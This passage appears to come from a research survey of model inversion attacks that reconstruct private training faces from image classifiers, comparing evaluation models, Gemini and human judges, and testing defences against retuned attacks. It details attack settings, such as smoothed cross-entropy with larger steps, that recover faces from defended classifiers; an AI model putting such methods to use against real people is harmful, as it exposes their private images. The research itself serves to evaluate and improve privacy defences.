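In every row, the VGG16 has the lowest attack accuracy and the highest yes rate. Most of the differences in yes rate are small, but they give no sign that the VGG16 leaks less than the other two, even though its lower attack accuracies suggest that it does.

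Shared origins may explain this result. The IR-152 and FaceNet64 started from face recognition networks in the face.evoLVe code library, while the VGG16 started from ImageNet weights. According to Peng and colleagues, the usual evaluation model for these images is also built on face.evoLVe. It would then share more features with the IR-152 and FaceNet64 than with the VGG16, and so accept more of their misleading images. The result is better evidence for the transfer argument than the control experiment, because all the images in a row come from the same attack.

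### People and Gemini disagree

The 2025 version of the study asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk the same question that a later version asked Gemini. Attack accuracies in the two versions are nearly identical, so the workers and Gemini probably saw mostly the same images. Their answers often differed greatly, as these percentages show.

| Attack | Private data | Public data | Target | Attack accuracy | People say yes | Gemini says yes |
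|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLG-MI | CelebA | CelebA | VGG16 | 98.7 | 75.5 | 73.7 |
| PLG-MI | CelebA | FFHQ | VGG16 | 88.7 | 69.4 | 48.5 |
| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ | ResNet-18 | 91.4 | 67.5 | 28.4 |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ | ResNet-18 | 95.9 | 76.9 | 34.5 |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces | ResNet-18 | 72.5 | 62.1 | 1.6 |

Human and Gemini judgments agree when the public and private images both come from CelebA. The gap between them grows as the two image sets differ more in style, reaching 60 points with a generator trained on artworks.

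Gemini may be rejecting the MetFaces reconstructions because they look painted. Its prompt mentions hair and lighting but doesn't tell it to ignore a painted style. It accepted only 1.6% of these reconstructions, compared with 4.4% of pairs of real photographs showing different people. A reconstruction should look at least as much like its target as a random stranger does, so something other than identity is probably lowering the acceptance rate.

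The workers may have been too generous, though. They said yes to 62–79% of the images from PPA, IF-GMI, PLG-MI and LOMMA, whichever target and public data were used. Someone who said yes about 70% of the time without looking closely would produce similar figures.

A smaller human study in the 2026 version points that way. Ho and colleagues showed each of 300 reconstructions from ten set-ups to four people and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of those that people had called a match and 22.88% of those they had called a failure. The only whole numbers that fit these percentages are 62 matches and 153 failures, so people accepted 29% of the images they agreed on. Even if all 85 discarded images had been matches, people would have accepted only 49% of the 300, which is difficult to reconcile with the earlier 62% to 79%.

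Discarding those 85 images also made the test easier for Gemini, because people had split evenly on them. Four people who each said yes at random 30% of the time would split evenly on 26% of images, and the actual figure was 28%. But the remaining verdicts can't be mostly guesswork, because Gemini agreed with them far more often than it would have by chance.

These error rates make it possible to correct Gemini's figures. If Gemini says yes to a share $a$ of true matches, a share $b$ of failures and a share $g$ of all images, the true share of matches is

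$$p = \frac{g - b}{a - b}$$

Adjusting for the error rates from real FaceScrub photographs changes the ResNet-18's 28.4% to 27% and MobileNet-V2's 47.2% to 48%. Using the error rates from the 215 reconstructions gives 8% and 34% instead. These lower figures are rough, because the 215 images came from several attacks and the MetFaces result shows that Gemini's error rates vary a lot between set-ups. Still, estimates of PPA's success on a single ResNet-18 range from 8% to the workers' 67.5%, all well below the original 91.4%.

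In another comparison, which used human judgment as the reference, Gemini had a false-positive rate of 15.1% and the evaluation model had a rate of 43.7%, so Gemini was clearly the better judge by that test. But 43.7% is much lower than the 70% to 90% in the table of six classifiers, so the evaluation model's measured false-positive rate depends on who decides which reconstructions have failed.

### An evaluation model trained to resist adversarial examples

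Smith and colleagues changed the evaluation model in a different way. They kept the Inception-v3 architecture and the private photographs, but used adversarial training. At each step, this method looks for the small change $\delta$ to a photograph that most increases the loss, and then trains the network on the altered photograph:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(E_\theta(x + \delta),\, y\big)$$

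Here $E_\theta$ is the evaluation model with weights $\theta$, $y$ is the right person, and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. With $\epsilon$ set to 0.031 and ten steps to find each $\delta$, the resulting network classifies 93.3% of unseen FaceScrub photographs correctly, compared with 96.9% for the standard one.

The reason for trying this comes from *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026), which distinguishes robust features from non-robust ones. Non-robust features are patterns that help to classify new photographs but are invisible to people and easy to disrupt. To test whether relying on non-robust features protects privacy, the researchers trained networks to depend on them as much as possible. One such ResNet-152 classified 94.1% of unseen FaceScrub photographs correctly, yet PPA's attack accuracy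 on it was only 5.8% in tests by Smith and colleagues. A network can evidently recognise people by features that are of little use for reconstructing their faces.

A standard evaluation model may therefore wrongly accept a face because of patterns that people cannot see, which would account for the false positives, or wrongly reject a face with the right visible structure because those patterns are missing. Adversarial training makes a network rely more on visible structure, so Smith and colleagues scored the same saved images with both evaluation models.

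The next table shows accuracies, in percent, for PPA run with its published settings against ResNet-152 targets. Two FaceScrub targets were trained adversarially, with $\epsilon$ at 0.01 and 0.031.

| Training of the target | Standard evaluation model | Adversarially trained evaluation model | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3 | 46.3 | 0.806 |
| Mixup | 48.8 | 33.1 | 0.932 |
| Adversarial, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 67.6 | 93.4 | 0.758 |
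| Adversarial, $\epsilon = 0.031$ | 43.0 | 90.1 | 0.849 |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5 | 6.9 | 1.217 |

Switching from the standard evaluation model to the other one more than doubles the measured attack accuracy for the target with the strongest adversarial training, from 0.430 to 0.901, for the same images. It cuts the accuracy for the ordinary target by almost half. The switch therefore changes which target appears much easier to attack, from the ordinary one to the adversarially trained one.

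For IF-GMI's images on CelebA, the scores for adversarially trained targets rose just as sharply (from 26.6% to 73.4% for the stronger version), but the score for the ordinary ResNet-152 also rose slightly, from 45.9% to 51.8%. So the standard evaluation model gives lower scores than its replacement on some ordinary targets and higher scores on others.

Smith and colleagues are right not to treat either evaluation model as ground truth, because each gives higher scores to images from targets trained the same way it was. If two ordinary networks can share misleading features, two adversarially trained ones presumably can too, so the 90.1% may be too high for the same reason that the 82.3% is. The problem is probably smaller for adversarially trained networks, because small invisible patterns fool them less easily.

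FaceNet, which was trained on other photographs, gives a result in between. The FaceNet distance to the nearest private photographs is 0.806 for images from the ordinary target, and 0.758 and 0.849 for images from the two adversarially trained targets. By this measure, all three targets leak about the same amount of private information. This is consistent with the claim that the standard measure undercounts reconstructions from adversarially trained targets, but not with the claim that those reconstructions are twice as good as the ordinary ones. People could settle the question by comparing the two sets of images side by side.

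### What feature distance and FID add

Participants in MIBench's user study chose images by how much they looked like the real person, so their choices can be used to check the automatic measures. Across the twelve attacks, these choices have a rank correlation of 0.54 with attack accuracy, 0.58 with FaceNet distance and 0.40 with FID. None of these correlations is high enough for the measure to replace human judgment, and the differences between them are too small to show which measure is best.

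Attack accuracy can differ from human judgment. LOMMA with GMI had an attack accuracy of 73.5%, but participants picked only 7% of its images. MIRROR's white-box version had less than half that accuracy, but participants picked its images more often than those of any other attack except PPA. The three most popular attacks all use StyleGAN generators, so participants may have rewarded realism as well as likeness. The study only compares attacks with each other, so a popular image may not be a good likeness.

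FID detects unrealistic images but doesn't measure whether they show the right person. The black-box attack C2FMI had one of the lowest FIDs, at 47.3, but participants picked 7% of its images. Its faces were realistic, but their FaceNet distance from the private photographs was the largest of any attack. FaceNet, in turn, can miss severe distortion. Both versions of MIRROR had the same average distance, 1.049, although the black-box version's faces were badly distorted.

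Distances measured with the evaluation model's own features are even less useful. In Qiu and colleagues' high-resolution test, GMI's images were closer to the private photographs by this measure than PPA's (135 compared with 168), even though PPA's attack accuracy was far higher. When a researcher uses the same network to measure both distance and accuracy, a flaw in that network can also distort both results.

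Researchers who reconstruct faces from embeddings have a stricter convention. In *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026), a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ of a photograph $x$ succeeds only if

$$\frac{f(\hat{x})^{\top} f(x)}{\lVert f(\hat{x}) \rVert\, \lVert f(x) \rVert} \ge \tau$$

where $f$ is a face recognition network other than the one under attack. The threshold $\tau$ comes from validation data, at the point where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. The study repeats the test with two networks, ArcFace and AdaFace, and averages the results. Unlike an evaluation model, this test can reject a face without assigning it to someone else. It could still accept an adversarial pattern that transfers, but the pattern would have to carry over to networks trained for a different task.

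### Which claims about transfer survive

The claim that one downloaded generator works against many classifiers still holds, but with lower success rates. Across the six FaceScrub targets, Gemini classified 27% to 47% of PPA's images as matches, compared with 4.4% for photographs of different people. If the correct false-positive rate is 22.88%, the margin is small for every target except MobileNet-V2. The Stanford Dogs result holds up well because the two measures are much closer, at 82.0% for attack accuracy and 74.6% for Gemini.

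The results also still support reusing attack settings across ordinary architectures, since none of the six targets stands out as a failure, but they don't support claims about which architecture is easiest to attack. In MIBench, PPA did much worse on MaxViT than on ResNet-152, but Gemini accepted 30.2% and 30.3% of the images from Ho and colleagues' versions of the same two architectures. That weakens the case that transformers resist inversion, although the networks in the two studies were trained separately.

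Attacks score worse with unsuitable public data under every judge, but the size of the drop varies. When FFHQ replaces CelebA as the public data, PLG-MI loses 10 points of attack accuracy against the VGG16, 6 points with human judges and 25 with Gemini. IF-GMI's success with MetFaces is in doubt because human judges largely confirmed it, while Gemini rejected it almost entirely. Gemini's result is hard to accept as it stands, since the model seems to be biased against painted faces.

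Attacks that need only labels have had less scrutiny. Ho and colleagues used Gemini to re-score BREP-MI on a VGG16 trained on CelebA, and attack accuracy fell from 80.9% with the evaluation model to 72.9% with Gemini. This modest drop suggests that searching with labels alone doesn't produce unusually many misleading images.

The results for defended classifiers change the most. Ho and colleagues re-scored PPA on a FaceScrub ResNet-101 trained in five ways. The TL-DMI defence freezes the early layers and trains only the later ones on the private photographs. The table gives percentages.

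| Training of the target | Attack accuracy | Gemini says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.7 | 28.7 |
| Last-stage shortcuts removed | 43.5 | 19.5 |
| Trained with shortcuts, then without | 42.5 | 18.4 |
| TL-DMI | 34.2 | 25.1 |
| Negative label smoothing | 16.6 | 10.5 |

TL-DMI prevents more than half of the successful reconstructions when measured by attack accuracy, but about one in eight when measured with Gemini. Ho and colleagues suggest that the frozen layers leave the target with features that the evaluation model doesn't share, so fewer misleading images transfer between the two. On this reading, TL-DMI mostly reduces false positives.

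Negative label smoothing lowers the score under every evaluation model, including FaceNet, so PPA's published settings do produce poor images against models trained with it on FaceScrub. Mixup has a smaller effect, lowering the score by 34 points under the standard evaluation model and 13 under the adversarially trained one. Changing the evaluation model can't show whether different attack settings would have produced better images.

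## Retuning the attack for each target: the adaptive tests of 2026

Researchers usually test a defended classifier by running PPA with its published settings. Low attack accuracy can mean that the classifier reveals little about the people it was trained on, or only that the settings don't suit that classifier. In October 2026, Smith and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart by changing the settings while keeping the generator and every target fixed.

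They call this an adaptive attack, a term from research on adversarial examples. Several defences in that field looked strong only because the standard attack got stuck, and they failed once researchers adjusted it.

### Thirteen ways to train a classifier

The study covers 13 training conditions. One is ordinary training, and the table describes the other 12.

| Training | What it changes |
|---|---|
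| MID | Penalises features that carry a lot of information about the input image |
| BiDO | Weakens the statistical link between image and features, and strengthens the link between features and label |
| TL-DMI | Freezes the early layers and trains only the later ones on private photographs |
| Negative label smoothing | Penalises the network for giving any weight to a wrong person |
| RoLSS | Removes the shortcuts from the network's last stage |
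| RoLSS-SSF | Weakens those shortcuts instead of removing them |
| Trap-MID | Trains the network to link a hidden trigger pattern to each person, so that the search finds the trigger instead of the face |
| MIDRE | Erases random parts of the training photographs |
| AT-AT | Makes the network rely on non-robust features |
| Mixup | Blends pairs of photographs and their labels |
| Adversarial training, at two strengths | Trains on photographs with small changes chosen to mislead the network |

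Ho, Koh and colleagues (2024) introduced the TL-DMI defense in *Model Inversion Robustness*. They expected a network to hold less private information if fewer of its layers were trained on private photographs. They used Fisher information, which measures how much a loss changes with small changes in a layer's weights, to choose which layers to freeze. The early layers mattered most for inversion and the last layers for classification, so freezing the early ones should harm the attack more than the classifier.

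Smith and colleagues trained 52 classifiers, using each kind of training on two architectures, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169, and two datasets, FaceScrub and CelebA. They attacked each classifier with the published version of PPA and two retuned versions.

### A different loss and a larger step

The published attack uses the Poincaré loss and a step size of 0.005, which it reduces after steps 30 and 40. Both retuned versions start at 0.05 and reduce the step size after steps 20, 30 and 40. They also replace the loss with a form of cross-entropy:

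$$L_\alpha = -\sum_{j=1}^{K} q_j \log p_j, \qquad q_c = 1 - \alpha + \frac{\alpha}{K}, \qquad q_j = \frac{\alpha}{K} \ \text{ for } j \neq c$$

Here $p_j$ is the target's score for person $j$, $c$ is the person under attack and $K$ is the number of people. One version sets $\alpha$ to 0, which gives ordinary cross-entropy. The other sets it to −0.05, which applies negative label smoothing to the attack's loss instead of to the classifier's training.

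The gradient with respect to the raw output for person $c$ is $p_c - q_c$. With ordinary cross-entropy, $q_c$ is 1 and the gradient approaches 0 at high scores. With $\alpha = -0.05$ and 530 people, $q_c$ is about 1.05, so the gradient is still about −0.05 at a score of 1 and the search keeps changing the face.

The larger step addresses unevenness in the loss, which a defence can create. A search with small steps can then settle in a shallow local minimum far from the right face, but one with larger steps may get past it.

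### What retuning recovered

The table gives results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub, in percent. The last three columns show attack accuracy under the standard evaluation model.

| Training | Test accuracy | Published settings | Cross-entropy, large steps | Smoothed cross-entropy, large steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3 | 82.3 | 86.1 | 96.9 |
| Mixup | 97.1 | 48.8 | 90.6 | 87.1 |
| BiDO | 92.0 | 75.4 | 57.5 | 87.6 |
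| Trap-MID | 92.6 | 40.1 | 85.1 | 87.3 |
| Adversarial, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 92.8 | 67.6 | 71.7 | 84.2 |
| MIDRE | 94.1 | 45.6 | 42.1 | 70.4 |
| Negative label smoothing | 91.1 | 10.5 | 46.7 | 69.2 |
| Adversarial, $\epsilon = 0.031$ | 89.1 | 43.0 | 54.5 | 63.2 |
| RoLSS | 88.6 | 47.4 | 58.4 | 63.1 |
| MID | 95.0 | 39.1 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| RoLSS-SSF | 86.9 | 34.3 | 44.2 | 49.2 |
| TL-DMI | 89.1 | 15.1 | 36.7 | 45.9 |
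| AT-AT | 94.1 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 4.9 |

With the published settings, negative label smoothing seems to prevent 87% of the successful reconstructions that PPA gets from the ordinary classifier. When each classifier faces the attack that works best against it, the figure falls to 29%. Trap-MID loses most of its protection, falling from 51% to 10%, while TL-DMI falls from 82% to 53%, which is still substantial.

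Smith and colleagues report the best of the three attacks for each target. A real attacker would need an evaluation model to choose it that way, but could instead use smoothed cross-entropy with large steps on every target with little loss. That combination is the best attack on ten of the 13 targets and within 4 points of the best on the other three. It also beat the published settings on all 13 ResNet-152 classifiers trained on CelebA. The experiment is strong evidence against reusing PPA's published settings on defended classifiers, but it doesn't show that each target needs its own settings.

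Retuning helped more against some targets than others. On CelebA, it raised attack accuracy from 45.9% to 69.5% on the ordinary ResNet-152, but only from 34.0% to 35.9% on the one trained with negative label smoothing as a defence. Compared with the ordinary model, the defended one therefore looks stronger after retuning. On FaceScrub with DenseNet-169, retuning raised attack accuracy against the same defence from 20.8% to 83.9%.

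FaceNet distances suggest that the largest gains are real. For negative label smoothing on FaceScrub with ResNet-152, the average distance to the nearest private photograph fell from 1.217 to 0.796, slightly below the 0.806 for the ordinary classifier under the published settings. Some other gains are less certain. Attack accuracy on the ordinary CelebA classifier rose by 24 points, but the distance fell only from 0.852 to 0.838. For the FaceScrub classifier with weaker adversarial training, accuracy rose by 17 points while the distance grew slightly. In those cases, part of the gain may come from images that suit the evaluation model better without looking more like the person.

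The paper that introduced negative label smoothing had already reported attempts to break it with other attack settings. According to Smith and colleagues, those attempts tested cross-entropy and a larger step size only separately, and so missed the combination that worked. Smith and colleagues changed both at once and didn't run the Poincaré loss with the larger step, so their results don't show how much each change contributes.

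### Was the Poincaré loss a mistake?

These results seem to contradict the 2022 PPA experiments, in which the Poincaré loss beat cross-entropy by 18 points. Struppek and colleagues had tried three step sizes with cross-entropy, so they had not just reused a step size chosen for the Poincaré loss.

On undefended classifiers, however, plain cross-entropy is still not clearly better. The next table compares the three attacks on the four undefended targets, in percent.

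| Target | Published settings | Cross-entropy, large steps | Smoothed cross-entropy, large steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, FaceScrub | 82.3 | 86.1 | 96.9 |
| DenseNet-169, FaceScrub | 89.0 | 82.8 | 97.8 |
| ResNet-152, CelebA | 45.9 | 45.9 | 69.5 |
| DenseNet-169, CelebA | 50.3 | 47.4 | 67.4 |

With large steps, plain cross-entropy ranges from 6 points worse to 4 points better than the published settings. Only the smoothed version gives the improvement of 9 to 24 points, and the 2022 comparison did not include it. Struppek and colleagues were right that vanishing gradients are a problem, but on these targets the smoothed loss seems to solve it better than the Poincaré loss does. Their comparison also used a different target (a ResNeSt-101) and a different schedule for reducing the step size, so the two sets of results don't directly conflict.

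The new settings also don't carry over to every attack. Smith and colleagues applied them to IF-GMI on the 13 ResNet-152 classifiers trained on FaceScrub, and the settings helped on only three. The clearest gain was again on the classifier trained with negative label smoothing, where attack accuracy rose from 8.7% to 53.2%. On the ordinary classifier, smoothed cross-entropy lowered attack accuracy from 97.6% to 90.8%, and plain cross-entropy lowered it to 78.1%. They suspect that increases other than tenfold would work better for IF-GMI, but did not test this.

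### Classifiers that are too sure about strangers

A small example by Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting shows how an attack can finish early with a wrong result. They trained a network to sort points on a plane into three classes. The attack started from a point in one class and moved it until the network was 95% confident that it belonged to another class.

| Training labels | Steps needed | Where the attack stopped |
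|---|---|---|
| Positive smoothing | 3,113 | 0.65 from the nearest training point |
| Ordinary | 763 | 3.23 from the nearest training point |
| Negative smoothing | 53 | Near the class boundary, far from the training points |

Negative smoothing sets the label for the correct class above 1, which no score can reach. Training therefore keeps raising that class's raw output, and the network becomes very confident almost everywhere except at the boundaries. The attack reaches its target score as soon as it crosses a boundary. Running the attack for 5,000 steps didn't help, because it still stayed near the boundary.

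In *Confidently Wrong* (November 2026), Zhang, Lan and colleagues tested face classifiers for the same problem, high confidence in the faces of strangers, which they call *false certainty*. They showed each classifier faces of people it had not learned and averaged its highest score for each face. The average was 0.42 for an ordinary FaceScrub classifier, 0.60 with BiDO, 0.88 with MIDRE and 0.90 with negative label smoothing. They also trained eight versions of each defence, with different strengths but similar test accuracy. Within each defence, the versions with more false certainty were harder to attack, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.96.

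PPA starts with strangers' faces, so the target's false certainty can affect it from the start. If the target gives many strangers high scores for person 12, the attack can't reliably use those scores to choose good starting points. During the search, the score for the attacked person rises to nearly 1 while the face is still far from that person's photographs, which the researchers call premature saturation. On the ordinary classifier, the score rises more slowly and the face moves steadily closer.

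To test whether confidence matters, the researchers did the opposite of the rescaling that had made an ordinary classifier harder to attack. They divided a defended classifier's raw outputs by a constant, the temperature, to make its scores less extreme. Raising the temperature from 4 to 35 lowered average confidence in strangers from 0.90 to 0.37 and raised attack accuracy from 29% (24% in the paper's introduction) to 84%. The researchers present this as a test of their explanation, but it also amounts to an adaptive attack, because anyone with the weights can divide the outputs too.

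It is less clear which stage of the attack the temperature helps. As in the earlier rescaling, the temperature has no effect on the Poincaré loss, so if the researchers kept that default here, the rise of 55 points must come from the two selection stages. That is hard to reconcile with what Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting found, which is that negative smoothing disrupts the attack mainly during the search and hardly affects the final selection. In their tests, the search gradients stayed unstable even when cross-entropy replaced the Poincaré loss.

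A classifier can also resist an attack without false certainty. With Mixup, average confidence was only 0.27, and PPA's attack accuracy was 10.9%. Soft labels alone don't explain this result, since positive label smoothing also softens the labels and left attack accuracy at 86.3%, so blending the photographs seems to matter too. BiDO+, a version of BiDO trained with extra photographs of strangers, had an even lower average confidence of 0.22, but PPA's attack accuracy on it was 52.4%, close to the 49.4% for BiDO.

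Zhang, Lan and colleagues recommend Mixup as a defence with fewer practical drawbacks because it doesn't make the classifier overconfident. Defences that do can make the classifier accept more strangers. With a threshold that accepts 95% of enrolled people, the negatively smoothed classifier also accepted 97.6% of strangers, compared with 19.4% for the ordinary one.

But Zhang, Lan and colleagues tested Mixup only with the attacks' default settings. When Smith and colleagues retuned the attack, its accuracy on a Mixup classifier rose from 48.8% to 90.6%, which removed most of the apparent protection. Both studies drew Mixup's blending proportion from a Beta distribution, but Smith and colleagues set its parameter to 0.4, which mostly gives blends dominated by one photograph, while Zhang, Lan and colleagues set it to 2.5, which favours more even blends. More even blends may protect better,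 but the 10.9% result doesn't show that they would protect against a retuned attack.

### Robust and non-robust features

Even after retuning, attack accuracy on the 13 FaceScrub targets ranges from 6% to 97%. Torp, Smith and Breuer argue that how much a classifier leaks depends on the kind of feature it uses, whereas many defences assume that it leaks less if it stores less information about its training photographs.

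They trained one network on photographs with more than 97% of the pixels deleted. PPA still reached 59.2%, compared with 63.4% for a network trained on complete photographs and stopped early to give it similar test accuracy. The generator can supply a whole face, so the classifier only has to indicate which features belong to the person. In another experiment, they shuffled the labels, and the network memorised almost all of them, but the attack failed. This is weaker evidence, because a class of randomly assigned photographs has no common face to reconstruct.

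They explain this by distinguishing robust from non-robust features. A classifier can guide the generator towards a recognisable face only if it relies on robust, visible features.

AT-AT, short for anti-adversarial training, tests this directly. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \min_{\delta} L(\theta, x + \delta, y')\right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $y$ is the right person, $y'$ is a randomly chosen wrong one and $\delta$ is a very small change to the photograph $x$. Suppose a photograph shows person 12. The method finds a change that makes the network answer "person 40", then trains it to give that answer more readily. The first term keeps the network accurate on unaltered photographs.

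The researchers trained ten ResNet-152 networks and randomly chose five to get the extra term. Average attack accuracy was 84% without the term and 6.5% with it. AT-AT might still have defeated only the published attack settings, as other defences had, but two retuned attacks did no better on the FaceScrub ResNet-152. That supports the explanation, although two attacks are not an exhaustive search.

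### Can robustness predict leakage?

If the explanation is right, a classifier that is hard to mislead with small changes should be easy to invert. Torp, Smith and Breuer measured robust accuracy, the share of photographs that a classifier still gets right when four standard attacks may each change every pixel by at most $\epsilon$. They then fitted a formula for expected attack accuracy $\mu$:

$$\ln\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 A_0 + \beta_2 A_{0.0025} + \beta_3 A_{0.0005} + \beta_4 A_{0.00001}$$

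$A_0$ is ordinary test accuracy, and every other $A$ is robust accuracy at the $\epsilon$ shown. On 18 classifiers that were undefended or trained with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI, the formula had a pseudo-R² of 0.952, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The researchers left out defences that interfere with the attack's gradients, such as negative label smoothing, because they expected those to work in other ways.

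Smith and colleagues tested the formula on 32 classifiers with other defences, either Mixup or adversarial training. They predicted the results first with the published coefficients, then with coefficients refitted to 16 classifiers of the original four kinds. The last column gives the root mean square error in percentage points of attack accuracy.

| Coefficients | Attack | Evaluation model | Pseudo-R² | Error |
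|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Published settings | Standard | 0.317 | 34.3 |
| Refitted | Published settings | Standard | 0.598 | 28.1 |
| Refitted | Best of three | Standard | 0.655 | 20.5 |
| Refitted | Published settings | Adversarially trained | 0.701 | 16.4 |
| Refitted | Best of three | Adversarially trained | 0.740 | 15.6 |

Refitting alone accounts for about two thirds of the rise from 0.317 to 0.740, so the full rise overstates the importance of retuning. The fair starting point is 0.598. From there, retuning alone adds 0.06 and changing the evaluation model alone adds 0.10. Retuning still reduces the error by almost 8 points under the standard evaluation model, so some of the exceptions to the original rule came from poor attack settings.

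The refitted formula can also be badly wrong about individual classifiers. Smith and colleagues left AT-AT out of the main fit because it is designed to manipulate robustness. If we put the AT-AT ResNet-152's accuracies on FaceScrub into the formula fitted to the best attacks and the standard evaluation model, it predicts an attack accuracy of 94%, but the measured value is 5.8%. AT-AT is far outside the range of the fitted data, but it is also the best evidence for the theory, so a formula that expresses the theory should hold there. The formula is better read as a summary of fairly similar classifiers than as a general law.

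### Gradients that a generator can follow

Peng and colleagues explain differences between targets by how much of the pixel gradient the generator can use. Their alignment score is

$$\cos\phi = \frac{\lVert P_x \nabla_x L \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_x L \rVert}$$

where $P_x$ keeps only the part of the gradient that small changes in the latent vector can produce. A score of 1 means that the generator can follow the whole gradient, and a score of 0 means that it can follow none of it.

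They tested whether better alignment makes a classifier easier to attack by training a low-resolution face classifier further with a reward for alignment. They used part of the image generator Stable Diffusion to estimate the directions of realistic change, and measured the alignment scores below on training photographs.

| Alignment score | Test accuracy (%) | Attack accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
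| 0.175 (before the extra training) | 96.5 | 77.9 |
| 0.253 | 94.9 | 79.7 |
| 0.339 | 93.8 | 80.8 |
| 0.406 | 91.8 | 69.7 |

Almost doubling the score raised attack accuracy by 3 points, and raising the score further lowered attack accuracy by 11 points. Peng and colleagues attribute the fall to the classifier's declining accuracy. The earlier rise was in the direction they predicted and came despite falling test accuracy, but it was small.

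Alignment predicted leakage poorly across Smith and colleagues' high-resolution targets, with a pseudo-R² of 0.085 on the 32 classifiers not used in the fit. The next table compares alignment with robustness for some of the FaceScrub ResNet-152 targets. The table gives robust accuracy at $\epsilon = 0.0005$, and the researchers measured alignment while running PPA with its published settings.

| Training | Robust accuracy (%) | Alignment | Attack accuracy, published settings (%) | Attack accuracy, best of three (%) |
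|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.3 | 0.144 | 82.3 | 96.9 |
| Adversarial, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 92.0 | 0.420 | 67.6 | 84.2 |
| Mixup | 78.9 | 0.077 | 48.8 | 90.6 |
| Negative label smoothing | 78.4 | 0.216 | 10.5 | 69.2 |
| TL-DMI | 0.0 | 0.034 | 15.1 | 45.9 |
| Trap-MID | 0.0 | 0.011 | 40.1 | 87.3 |
| AT-AT | 0.0 | 0.021 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

Negative label smoothing fits both explanations once the attack is retuned. The classifier trained with it is nearly as robust as the ordinary one, and its gradients are better aligned. Eyes, noses and mouths are visible in images of those gradients even during the attack that reached only 10.5%, so the information was available but the attack did not exploit it with the published settings. Similarly, Mixup's high robust accuracy was a better indicator of leakage under another attack than the 48.8% was.

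Trap-MID fits neither. It has no robust accuracy at this $\epsilon$ and the lowest alignment in the table, yet the best attack succeeds on it almost twice as often as on TL-DMI. Its low alignment may reflect the path the published attack takes, since the trigger is meant to lead the search away from the face. Other settings may take a path with more useful gradients. But its robustness doesn't depend on the inversion attack, so that explanation can't account for the gap between Trap-MID and TL-DMI. Their robust accuracies are also close at $\epsilon = 0.00001$, at 85.6% for Trap-MID and 83.6% for TL-DMI.
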